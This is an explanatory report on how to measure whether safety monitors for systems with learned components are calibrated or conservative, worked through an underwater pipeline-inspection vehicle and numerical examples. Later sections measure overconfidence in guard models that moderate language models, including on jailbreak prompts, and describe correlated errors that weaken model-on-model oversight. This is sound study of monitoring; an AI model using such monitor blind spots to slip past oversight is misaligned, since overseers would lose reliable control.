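# Calibrated and conservative confidence in safety monitors for systems with learned components

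## What does a safety monitor's confidence refer to?

A safety monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports whether the system is safe and will remain so, or how probable that is. The idea comes from dependability engineering, the discipline of keeping machines working despite faults. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional form, in which experts write safety rules in advance and the monitor checks measurements of the system and its surroundings against them. For example, a collision warning sounds if a vehicle is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast towards it.

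A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image or one that turns sensor readings into steering commands. Learned components are harder to monitor because engineers tend to use them where nobody could write the specification, so there is usually no simpler way to work out the right answer and compare it with the component's output. Many monitors for these systems therefore report a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the monitor's stated probability that a named event holds. In this report, a high value always means "probably safe" or "this assumption probably holds". But monitors differ in which event they name, so two monitors can report 0.95 at the same moment for different events.

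### What testing and proof leave open

Gaining trust in a self-driving car by test driving would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles, according to studies cited by Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, one of them by the RAND Corporation. Even a network that handled every tested case may still fail on the next one. Jha and colleagues explain that a neural network fits an extremely sophisticated curve to its training examples, and that changing a few pixels of an image can flip the result. They add that failures of safety-critical systems often come from unanticipated cases that do not resemble their neighbours, and they call it reckless to assume that good performance is robust. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say more mildly that design, testing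 and proof all supply evidence, but none of them can guarantee that the system will meet only what its designers anticipated.

Formal verification examines every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, so the result applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits. Engineers can check a model of how a hull responds to its rudder, but nobody can fully check, before use, a model of what a perception network will output for every image it might receive at sea. The safety proof therefore holds only under certain conditions on the starting state, the dynamics or the sensors, and each such condition is called a verification assumption.

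### An underwater vehicle and its assumptions

The position paper *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. The vehicle has to follow the pipe at a steady distance and avoid obstacles without losing the pipe. A forward sonar scans for obstacles and a side-looking sonar tracks the pipe. The vehicle has three learned components. An obstacle detector estimates the distance and size of the nearest obstacle, a perception network estimates the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipe, and a neural controller turns these estimates into actuator commands.

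The team modelled the vehicle and its surroundings and ran Verisig, a tool that computes which states a system with a neural controller can reach. The perception network was too complex to include. In its place they put an assumption: the network's readings are accurate up to an error bound. The paper lists six assumptions in all, and calls them a subset of those behind the proof:

- the vehicle's true state lies in the set of starting states for which verification passed;
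- the vehicle behaves as the dynamics model predicts;
- the error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded;
- the errors in range and heading to the pipe are bounded;
- the detector misses no obstacle;
- the detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

The assumptions about dynamics and perception will likely fail at times. Particles in the water can degrade the sonar image, or a strong current can make the vehicle turn less than the model predicts. In either case, the vehicle may hit an obstacle even though the proof is correct.

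A monitor cannot directly check whether an assumption holds. The assumption about obstacle distance is that the true and observed distances differ by at most some ε, but the vehicle has only the observed distance. The monitor also cannot observe the future. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), describes monitors that observe only part of what has happened so far and output "true", "false" or "unknown". On the underwater vehicle, such a monitor would output "unknown" most of the time. A probability at least separates the nearly certain cases from the doubtful ones.

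### What happens when the number drops

A monitor's confidence is useful if the system acts on it. When confidence is too low, the system takes a safer action, called the fallback, which may be switching to a backup controller, stopping, or calling a human. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee with a simple safe one and uses a monitor to select between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to try out new and complex controllers safely on critical systems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again. This is useful because the safe controller may perform worse. Zheng and colleagues give emergency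 braking, a safe hover and restricted speed as examples of safe control. They also describe a gentler intervention called shielding, in which the monitoring layer rejects or modifies a single action and leaves the learned controller in charge.

In the position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues propose that a drop in confidence, rather than a detected fault, should trigger the reaction. They leave the reaction's design to future work.

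Simplex is appealing partly because its safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, so engineers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, claims that this independence requires conditions that a widely used certification pattern violates. An older difficulty is that the monitor needs its own picture of the world to judge an action, and Jha and colleagues see problems with both ways of building one. If a monitor that checks whole plans builds its picture with conventional software, the picture will probably be less accurate than the learned one and cause false alarms. If it relies on learned perception, the safety argument again depends on a learned component, and the monitor can only establish that an action is safe given that picture.

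### Four events that people call confidence

The later paper *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety event for the vehicle. The vehicle counts as safe at a given moment if its distance to the pipe stays between 10 and 50 metres, the range of the side sonar, for the next 30 seconds. The candidates below are stated in terms of this event.

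| Event | In the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|
| The component's output is correct | The network's estimate of the distance to the pipe is within the error bound |
| The input resembles the training data | The sonar image looks like the images used in training |
| A verification assumption holds | The vehicle answers a turn command as the dynamics model predicts |
| The whole system stays safe for a stated time | The vehicle keeps between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds |

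The rows overlap a little. The bounded error in the first row is also one of the six assumptions, because the proof needs it.

Researchers have often treated resemblance to the training data as a stand-in for correctness. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows why that is risky. The set of inputs a network gets right changes when engineers swap in another network, but resemblance depends only on the task and the training data. The paper tested an image classifier on brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. A monitor that rejects every image brightened by a factor of 2 as unfamiliar therefore rejects about four correct answers for each wrong one. Accepting every familiar image also lets errors through,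 since the classifier got about 6% of the unaltered images wrong even though they come from the same collection as the training data.

Inspecting the network's internal features can expose some of these errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and yield a confident estimate even though the features the network normally relies on for that estimate are absent. Checking for those features gives better evidence about the output than resemblance does, but still only about one component.

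High confidence in one component's output may not indicate whether the whole system is safe. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Jha and colleagues recount from the accident report that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her tracking history to predict her path, and it never established where she was going. High confidence that something was in the road would have been justified throughout, but it would not have shown whether the car was about to hit it.

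Errors can also be harmless. The vehicle's controller issues a command every two seconds, and the safe band is 40 metres wide. If the vehicle is in the middle of that band, one bad sonar reading may cause a slightly wrong turn, which the next command corrects. Similarly, Dario and colleagues note that operating a system outside the conditions it was designed for may degrade its performance without creating a safety problem.

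A broken assumption need not lead to a failure either. If a current makes the vehicle turn less than predicted while it runs parallel to the pipe, 30 metres away, the dynamics assumption is false but the vehicle is still safe. How often this happens depends on the assumptions and the situation. In the composition paper's simulated missions, Ruchkin and colleagues found that only 6% of the runs with broken assumptions were still safe. But those missions left little room for error, because they sent the vehicle towards the pipe and required a sharp left turn. The team had also looked for assumptions whose failure would coincide with real danger. If a proof used more cautious assumptions, many more violations would be harmless.

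*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) separates the event its confidence refers to from the detection of unfamiliar images, in a way that others could copy. The system is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera, and the confidence is the probability that the aircraft is less than 2 metres from the centreline. When a detector for unfamiliar images fires, the current image counts for less as evidence of the aircraft's position, but the confidence still refers to that position. The choice of event still needs care, because the paper classes the 2-metre limit as a matter of reliability and reserves the word "safety" for not running off the side of the runway.

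### A frequency over which runs?

On any particular mission the current is either too strong for the dynamics model or it is not. A probability needs a population of cases behind it. In the composition paper Ruchkin and colleagues obtain one by treating each run as a random draw of three unknowns: the starting state, the dynamics, and the measurement model, which turns true states into sensor readings. Nobody knows the distribution behind the draw. The monitor has only the readings so far, y₁ to yₙ, and what it tries to estimate is

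$$\Pr(\text{the run is safe} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_n),$$

which in words is the fraction of safe runs among all runs in the population that would have produced these readings.

Suppose the population is 10,000 inspection missions with a certain mix of starting positions, currents and water clarity. In 100 of them, the readings after one minute show the same sluggish response to a turn command. All the assumptions behind the proof hold in 85 of those 100, and the vehicle stays in the safe band for the next 30 seconds in 90. Given these readings, the right confidence is 0.85 in the assumptions and 0.90 in safety. If the fleet then moves to an estuary with strong currents, identical readings might come from missions in which the assumptions hold only 40 times in 100. The right confidence in the assumptions would then be 0.40, even though the monitor's code and inputs are the same. A confidence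 is therefore incomplete unless the population is stated.

Engineers can interpret a monitor's confidence as a degree of belief or as a frequency. Asaadi and colleagues use Bayesian methods partly because these formalize the everyday, subjective idea of confidence. A practical advantage of the frequency interpretation is that engineers can use a log of past missions to show that a stated confidence is wrong. Two missions rarely produce identical readings, so engineers group cases by the confidence the monitor reported. To assess calibration, they compare that confidence with how often the event occurred in each group.

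### Why assumptions give a floor

Suppose that a set of assumptions A is sufficient, meaning that the proof establishes safety whenever all of A holds. Let S be the event that the system stays safe and o the observations so far. The safe runs are those in which A holds, all of which are safe, together with the lucky runs in which A fails and nothing bad happens:

$$\Pr(S \mid o) = \Pr(A \mid o) + \Pr(\neg A \mid o)\,\Pr(S \mid \neg A, o) \;\ge\; \Pr(A \mid o).$$

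In the invented example, the probability of safety is 0.85 + 0.15 × 5/15 = 0.90. The second term cannot be negative, so the probability that the assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety, whatever happens when they fail.

The bound still limits overconfidence when the monitor is imperfect. Ruchkin and colleagues prove in the composition paper that if a monitor overstates the probability of sufficient assumptions by at most e, it overstates the probability of safety by at most e. If the monitor in the example had reported 0.95, it would have been 0.10 too high about the assumptions but only 0.05 too high about safety.

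Resemblance to the training data gives no such lower bound, because no proof leads from "this sonar image looks familiar" to "the vehicle will not hit anything". A correct output from one component doesn't give one either, unless the proof needs nothing else. The inequality depends on the proof, so the bound holds only if the proof's assumptions are complete and remain true for the whole period the safety claim covers. High confidence in the six assumptions listed for the underwater vehicle is not a lower bound if the proof also needs a seventh. In the position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues define confidence by assumptions that have held up to the current moment, and they leave its relation to a future time horizon as an open question. A current that sets in after ten seconds can invalidate a 30-second safety claim that looked sound at the start.

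The inequality also does not guarantee a high lower bound. If the assumptions are much stricter than safety requires, the monitor may correctly report 0.2 for a vehicle that is safe with probability 0.95, and trigger the fallback unnecessarily. The position paper's remedy is to count only the assumptions that matter at the moment. For example, once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it misses none is no longer relevant, and leaving it out can raise the bound without weakening the argument.

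## When is a confidence calibrated, and when is it conservative?

Suppose a log contains 1,000 moments at which a monitor reported 0.9. If the system stayed safe after 900 of them, and stated confidence matches observed frequency at every other value too, the monitor is calibrated. If the system stayed safe after at least 900, and the frequency is never below the stated confidence at any other value, the monitor is conservative. For an event E and a reported confidence p̂, *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) defines the two properties as

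$$\text{calibrated: } \Pr(E \mid \hat p = p) = p, \qquad \text{conservative: } \Pr(E \mid \hat p = p) \ge p, \qquad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

The definition of "conservative" requires E to be a desirable event, such as staying safe. Every calibrated monitor is also conservative, because equality satisfies the inequality. A monitor can be conservative without being calibrated, for example if it reports 0.7 for cases that turn out safe nine times in ten.

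Real monitors rarely meet either condition exactly, so engineers need to measure how far off they are.

### Measuring the gap

In the composition paper, Ruchkin and colleagues define three errors for a monitor M and an assumption A. They are the expected calibration error (ECE), the maximum calibration error (MCE) and the conservative calibration error (CCE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}(M,A) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,\lvert \Pr(A \mid M(y)) - M(y)\rvert\,\big]$$

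$$\mathrm{MCE}(M,A) = \max_{p \in [0,1]} \lvert \Pr(A \mid M(y)=p) - p \rvert$$

$$\mathrm{CCE}(M,A) = \max_{p \in [0,1]} \big[\,p - \Pr(A \mid M(y)=p)\,\big]$$

Here y is the sequence of readings the monitor has received, and M(y) is the confidence it reports for them. Pr(A | M(y) = p) is the fraction of cases with confidence p in which A holds. 𝔼_y is an average over the readings the system encounters, so confidence values that the monitor reports more often count for more in the ECE. Replacing A with the event that the system stays safe gives the error measured against safety itself.

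Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) were already widely used. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced conservative calibration error (CCE) because missed alarms are unsafe in a critical system, unlike false alarms. ECE and MCE use the absolute value of the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. CCE drops the absolute value, so the gap is positive only when the confidence exceeds the frequency. If CCE is zero or less, the monitor is conservative.

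MCE is at least as large as ECE, because the largest gap cannot be smaller than the average gap. It is also at least as large as CCE, because a signed gap cannot exceed its own absolute value. Either ECE or CCE can be the larger of the two. If a monitor's confidence is too low everywhere, its ECE is positive and its CCE is negative. If a monitor is calibrated in 990 of 1,000 cases but reports a confidence of 0.9 in the other ten, all of which end in failure, its ECE is only 0.009 but its CCE is 0.9.

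### A worked example

Suppose a monitor reports only two values over 1,000 cases.

| Confidence | Cases | Safe cases | Observed frequency | Confidence minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 744 | 0.93 | +0.02 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The three errors are

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.046, \qquad \mathrm{MCE} = 0.15, \qquad \mathrm{CCE} = \max(0.02,\,-0.15) = 0.02.$$

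This monitor's confidence is too high where engineers would trust it most. A confidence of 0.95 implies 40 failures in 800 cases, but there were 56, which is 40% more. It would take a statistical test to tell whether chance could explain the difference. The problem doesn't show up in the monitor's averages. Its ECE is below 0.05, and its mean confidence of 0.88 is slightly lower than the overall fraction of safe cases, 0.894.

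MCE does not reveal this problem. Its value of 0.15 comes from the cases with confidence 0.60, where the monitor was too cautious, and these cases also account for about two thirds of the ECE. An engineer who compares monitors by ECE alone can therefore pick the wrong one. A monitor whose confidence is always 0.03 too high has a lower ECE than one whose confidence is always 0.04 too low. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), for example, use ECE this way in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*. They predict from camera images whether a race car will stay on the track, and they choose the method of correcting the confidence that gives the lowest ECE among several.

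CCE gives the size of the worst overstatement but not how many cases it affects. *Conservative Safety Monitors* therefore adds an averaged version, the expected conservative calibration error, which is computed like the ECE but includes only the groups where confidence is too high. In the example, this error is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016.

Most monitors report so many different values that few cases share the same one. Ruchkin and colleagues sort the cases into ten bins of equal width and compare the average confidence in each bin with the observed frequency. Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose the top bin holds 100 cases with confidence 0.91, all safe, and 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 90 are safe. The average confidence and the frequency are both 0.95, so there is no gap between them, even though the confidence of 0.99 is 0.09 too high.

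In one of their own experiments, a standard control task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, they tuned a monitor to be more conservative. It became more conservative on average, but less conservative in the top bin, which holds predictions of 0.9 and above.

### When the monitor reports risk

Some monitors report the probability of failure instead of the probability of safety, which reverses the safe direction. A conservative risk estimate is at least as high as the observed failure rate. If R is the reported risk, the conservative error becomes

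$$\max_{r \in [0,1]} \big[\Pr(\text{failure} \mid R = r) - r\big].$$

In the example, confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 correspond to risks of 0.05 and 0.40, and the observed failure rates are 0.07 and 0.25. The error is still 0.02. Putting the risks into the original CCE formula by mistake would give 0.15, which comes from the cases where the monitor was cautious. With the same mistake, a monitor that always reported zero risk would score −0.106 and appear conservative. ECE and MCE are the same for risks as for confidences, because they don't depend on the direction of the error.

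### Why a useless monitor can pass both tests

Of the 1,000 cases in the example, 894 were safe. A monitor that always reports 0.894 is perfectly calibrated, and one that always reports zero is conservative. Neither helps decide when to trigger the fallback, because the number never changes. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that a monitor could "cheat" by always reporting the average probability, so they measure accuracy alongside calibration.

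One of their accuracy measures is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i - a_i)^2.$$

Here N is the number of cases, mᵢ is the confidence in case i, and aᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better.

The other is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Cases with confidence above a threshold are treated as safe. The curve plots the fraction of safe cases that pass against the fraction of unsafe cases that pass, as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen safe case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe case, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

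The table compares four monitors on the same 1,000 cases. The "corrected" monitor reports 0.93 and 0.75 where the original reported 0.95 and 0.60.

| Monitor | ECE | MCE | CCE | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 0.150 | 0.020 | 0.0944 | 0.65 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0896 | 0.65 |
| Always 0.894 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0948 | 0.50 |
| Always 0 | 0.894 | 0.894 | −0.894 | 0.8940 | 0.50 |

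The ROC area depends only on the order of the confidences, so correcting the two values leaves it at 0.65. For the same reason, a monitor with a high ROC area can still be severely overconfident.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a monitor separates safe from unsafe cases. The original monitor separates them to some extent, but it scores barely better than always reporting a confidence of 0.894. Its score is the sum of the average squared calibration gap, 0.0048, and the corrected monitor's score, 0.0896. The calibration gap cancels nearly all of the benefit of separating the cases.

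Brier scores are also hard to compare between data sets. A monitor that always reports the true average failure rate scores 0.25 if half of all cases fail and about 0.01 if one in a hundred fails. Ruchkin and colleagues explain their fairly high scores by noting that outcomes are always 0 or 1, so even a well-calibrated prediction near 0.5 adds to the score.

Their underwater-vehicle experiments show that a monitor can become more conservative while its calibration gets worse. One monitor multiplied two confidences, and another squared that product. Squaring lowers every value between 0 and 1 but keeps the order, and the ROC area was 0.82 for both. CCE against actual safety fell from 0.184 to −0.044, so the squared version was conservative on average over 20 runs. The standard deviation of its CCE was 0.08, however, so some runs were probably still overconfident. Squaring also worsened ECE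 from 0.107 to 0.239 and the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.235.

A monitor with better information about the system can still be worse calibrated. *Conservative Safety Monitors* simulated two water tanks that a controller had to keep from overflowing or running dry. One monitor used the true water levels, and another used a probability distribution over the levels, estimated from noisy sensors. The monitor with the true levels had a marginally higher ROC area (0.870 against 0.867), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about five times as large (0.0129 against 0.0025). It tended to understate safety because the model behind both monitors was deliberately pessimistic about the tanks.

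### Calibrated overall, overconfident in fog

Each of the errors defined so far is an average over all cases that received the same confidence. Suppose a vehicle's monitor reports a confidence of 0.90 on each of 1,000 trips, 100 of them in fog.

| Conditions | Trips | Confidence | Safe trips | Observed frequency | Confidence minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 0.90 | 828 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
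| Fog | 100 | 0.90 | 72 | 0.72 | +0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 0.90 | 0 |

Over all trips, ECE, MCE and CCE are zero. In fog the monitor implies 10 failures and there are 28. The monitor has marginal calibration, which means calibration over the whole population, but it lacks group-wise calibration, which requires

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid M(y) = p,\; G = g) = p$$

for every confidence p and every group g, where G is the group a case belongs to. Group-wise conservatism replaces the equality with "at least p". A monitor that is conservative in every group is also conservative overall, because the overall frequency at each confidence is a weighted average of the group frequencies. The table shows that the reverse does not hold.

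Gaps of this kind occur in real data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports that a classifier's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.017 to 0.116 across groups defined by ethnicity and education. The classifier worked on survey answers unrelated to safety, but a single overall figure would hide the same spread in a safety monitor.

Engineers have to choose which groups to check for calibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, studied this choice for predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. A predictor can give every member of a group the group's average and be perfectly calibrated on that group, yet treat its reliable members unfairly. Splitting the population into a few large groups leaves the same problem within each one. But calibration on every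 possible subgroup is unattainable from a small sample, since it would essentially require perfect predictions. Their compromise, multicalibration, requires approximate calibration on every group in a chosen family. The groups may overlap, but each must be large enough, and a simple computation on the available data must be able to identify its members.

For a safety monitor, "fog and speed above 60 km/h" could be such a group if the vehicle records visibility and speed, but "trips that ended in a crash" could not, because nobody can identify those trips in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a rain forecast. If a forecaster gives a city a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, the two dry days do not show that the forecast was wrong. Similarly, a confidence of 0.95 just before an accident does not by itself show that a monitor is miscalibrated,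 because 5 in 100 cases with that confidence should end badly.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to make an existing predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy. Multicalibration can require a lot of computation, though. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes full multicalibration as practically infeasible for predictions with more than a few classes, but a monitor that only distinguishes safe from unsafe has just two.

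Tests in fog show why the choice of groups needs care. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added synthetic fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to identify a marked object from four options. Confidence here means confidence that the answer is correct, not that the system is safe. At a visibility of about 2 metres, all five were guessing, with accuracy near 25%, but four still had an average confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. The fifth had low confidence throughout, even in light fog, where it was mostly right.

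For one model, the area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres of visibility to 0.53 at about 2 metres. Lowering that model's confidence in thick fog could restore calibration, but the confidence would still hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fauzan and Surya also estimated the visibility in the fog images of ImageNet-C, a common robustness benchmark. Its five severity levels corresponded to 55 to 110 metres, which changed the models' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. A model may therefore pass a test labelled "fog" without being tested in the thicker fog where its confidence fails.

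Other models keep their calibration in bad weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three detectors from the YOLO family kept an ECE below 0.03 in all conditions. Between clear weather and fog, ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.24 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.53 for DETR. So engineers have to measure in which conditions their own model is poorly calibrated. They also need a signed error such as CCE, because ECE does not show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

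The low ECE of the YOLO detectors also covers only the objects they reported. A missed pedestrian gets no confidence score, so the miss does not count towards the ECE. YOLO11m found 55% of pedestrians in clear daytime scenes and 36% at night, while its ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014.

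## Why should a monitor err towards low confidence?

Suppose a system can either continue or switch to its fallback. A failure costs L. The fallback costs c whether or not the system needed it, and for now assume that it always works. If the system would stay safe with probability p, continuing costs (1 − p)L on average, so continuing is the cheaper option when

$$(1-p)L < c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

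If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as using the fallback (L = 1000, c = 1), the threshold is 0.999. A system that is 99.8% likely to stay safe should still switch to the fallback, because a 0.2% chance of a loss of 1,000 is an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for the fallback.

Now suppose the monitor is wrong and the system acts on its number anyway.

| Stated confidence | True probability | Action | Expected cost | Expected cost of the right action |
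|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 0.995 | Continue | 5 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 0.9995 | Fallback | 1 | 0.5 |

The two errors are the same size, but overstating safety adds 4 to the expected loss, while understating it adds 0.5. At the extremes, an unnecessary fallback adds at most 1, while continuing into a certain failure adds 999. An error that doesn't cross the threshold adds nothing, because the action stays the same, as when a monitor reports 0.9995 and the truth is 0.9999.

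The threshold already accounts for this asymmetry, so it doesn't by itself justify lowering the confidence. If the monitor is calibrated, cases with a confidence of 0.9995 fail 5 times in 10,000, and continuing is correct. There is reason to err low only when the monitor may be wrong by an amount that nobody has measured, which is common with learned components.

### How overconfident are learned components?

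Modern neural networks remain significantly miscalibrated and are usually overconfident, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Some of the most detailed recent measurements are of guard models, which are learned safety monitors for language models. A guard model reads a user's prompt or a model's answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Its confidence usually refers to its own verdict, so 0.95 can mean "95% sure that this is unsafe".

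Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 data sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The lowest average ECE of any model was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for answers. On one set of prompts, three of the four models whose confidences they plotted gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

The errors also varied widely with the input. The first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. With two labels, the chosen verdict always has at least 50% confidence, so underconfidence alone cannot produce a gap of 68 points, and the model must have passed many harmful requests with high confidence. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from one chat model and 39.4% on answers from another.

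In one of their results, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags. This score implies that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 35 points must therefore come from confidence that was too low. A high ECE on unfamiliar inputs does not prove overconfidence, because such inputs can make confidence too low as well as too high.

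Newer guard models still have large calibration errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on seven data sets that were not used to train the paper's own model. Average ECE ranged from 0.0875 to 0.258. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but its ECE was 0.138, and it made more mistakes at above 90% confidence than the best-calibrated model. Even the lowest ECE, 0.0875, is nearly 90 times the 0.001 margin in the switching example. Most moderation decisions don't need a threshold as high as 0.999, but a monitor with errors this large could not reliably apply one.

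Lek and colleagues think the training method is to blame. A guard model usually learns to produce a single verdict word, so it can rely on a few telling phrases. They revealed prompts a tenth at a time, and several models jumped from a low probability of "unsafe" to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared. Their own model, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the whole text, was the best calibrated in the comparison. They also tested the same network with ordinary verdict prediction, but they compared only classification, not calibration, so the results don't establish that the new method caused the lower ECE.

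ECE also mixes harmless overconfidence with dangerous overconfidence. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, separated the two by measuring calibration on benign and harmful content separately. The benchmark has about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and six general-purpose language models had to decide whether to flag each one. All six were overconfident. Four of them show the range:

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE on benign items | ECE on harmful items |
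|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.172 | 0.080 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.063 | 0.310 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.264 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.730 | 0.030 |

OLMo has a much lower ECE than Llama, but it is overconfident when it lets harmful text through, whereas Llama is overconfident when it flags harmless text. Overall ECE would hide this problem even more in real traffic, which usually contains far less harmful content than this benchmark. If 1% of the items were harmful, OLMo's overall ECE would be at most 0.066, even though it would still miss more than half of the harmful ones.

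These six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Hu also tested gpt-5.4-mini, but OpenAI's interface does not reveal the probabilities the benchmark uses to compute ECE. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the strongest current models are calibrated.

### When the monitor fails on the same inputs

Suppose a component fails in 1,000 of 100,000 cases and a monitor misses 5% of failures in testing. If the monitor also misses 5% in operation, it passes 50 failures, and a case it passes has a probability of about 0.9995 of being safe. But the failures in operation may come from murky images that also confuse the monitor. If it then misses half of them, it passes 500 failures and the probability falls to about 0.995. These are the two probabilities from the switching example, so failures shared by the component and the monitor alone can cause the more harmful error.

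Jha and colleagues see no reason to assume that different learned systems reading the same sensors fail independently. For example, one of the monitors that Dario and colleagues built for a runway detector checks values from the detector's last layer before the output, so an image that distorts those values also affects the monitor.

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of this agreement may arise only because one wrong option was more tempting than the others. But more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the analysis accounted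 for which models came from the same company.

More directly relevant to monitoring, when one model judged another and both gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and warns of correlated failures when people rely on models to oversee models.

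Adding more monitors helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, the ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. An engineer who treats ten agreeing judges as independent will therefore compute a confidence that is too high. Jha and colleagues consider independent failures more plausible between different kinds of sensor, such as radar and a camera.

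### Caution in the estimate or in the threshold?

Some engineers would object to any deliberate lowering of confidence. They would argue that a monitor should report the best calibrated probability it can, and that whoever acts on it should put all the caution into the threshold. Their reason is that the consequences of failure should affect only the decision, and these differ between users.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) come close to this position in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*. They argue that an uncertainty measure gets its meaning from how the rest of the system uses it, and they treat the decision-making software as the part that calibrates the measure against the system's costs.

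Hu's results illustrate how much the costs matter. The benchmark scores a moderator by

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss},$$

where π is the share of harmful content, λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and FA and Miss are the two error rates. With 5% harmful content and equal costs, OLMo scores 0.120 and Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.181, so OLMo is the cheaper choice. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo scores 0.364 and Qwen 0.220. A developer who builds one user's costs into the monitor makes it worse for another user.

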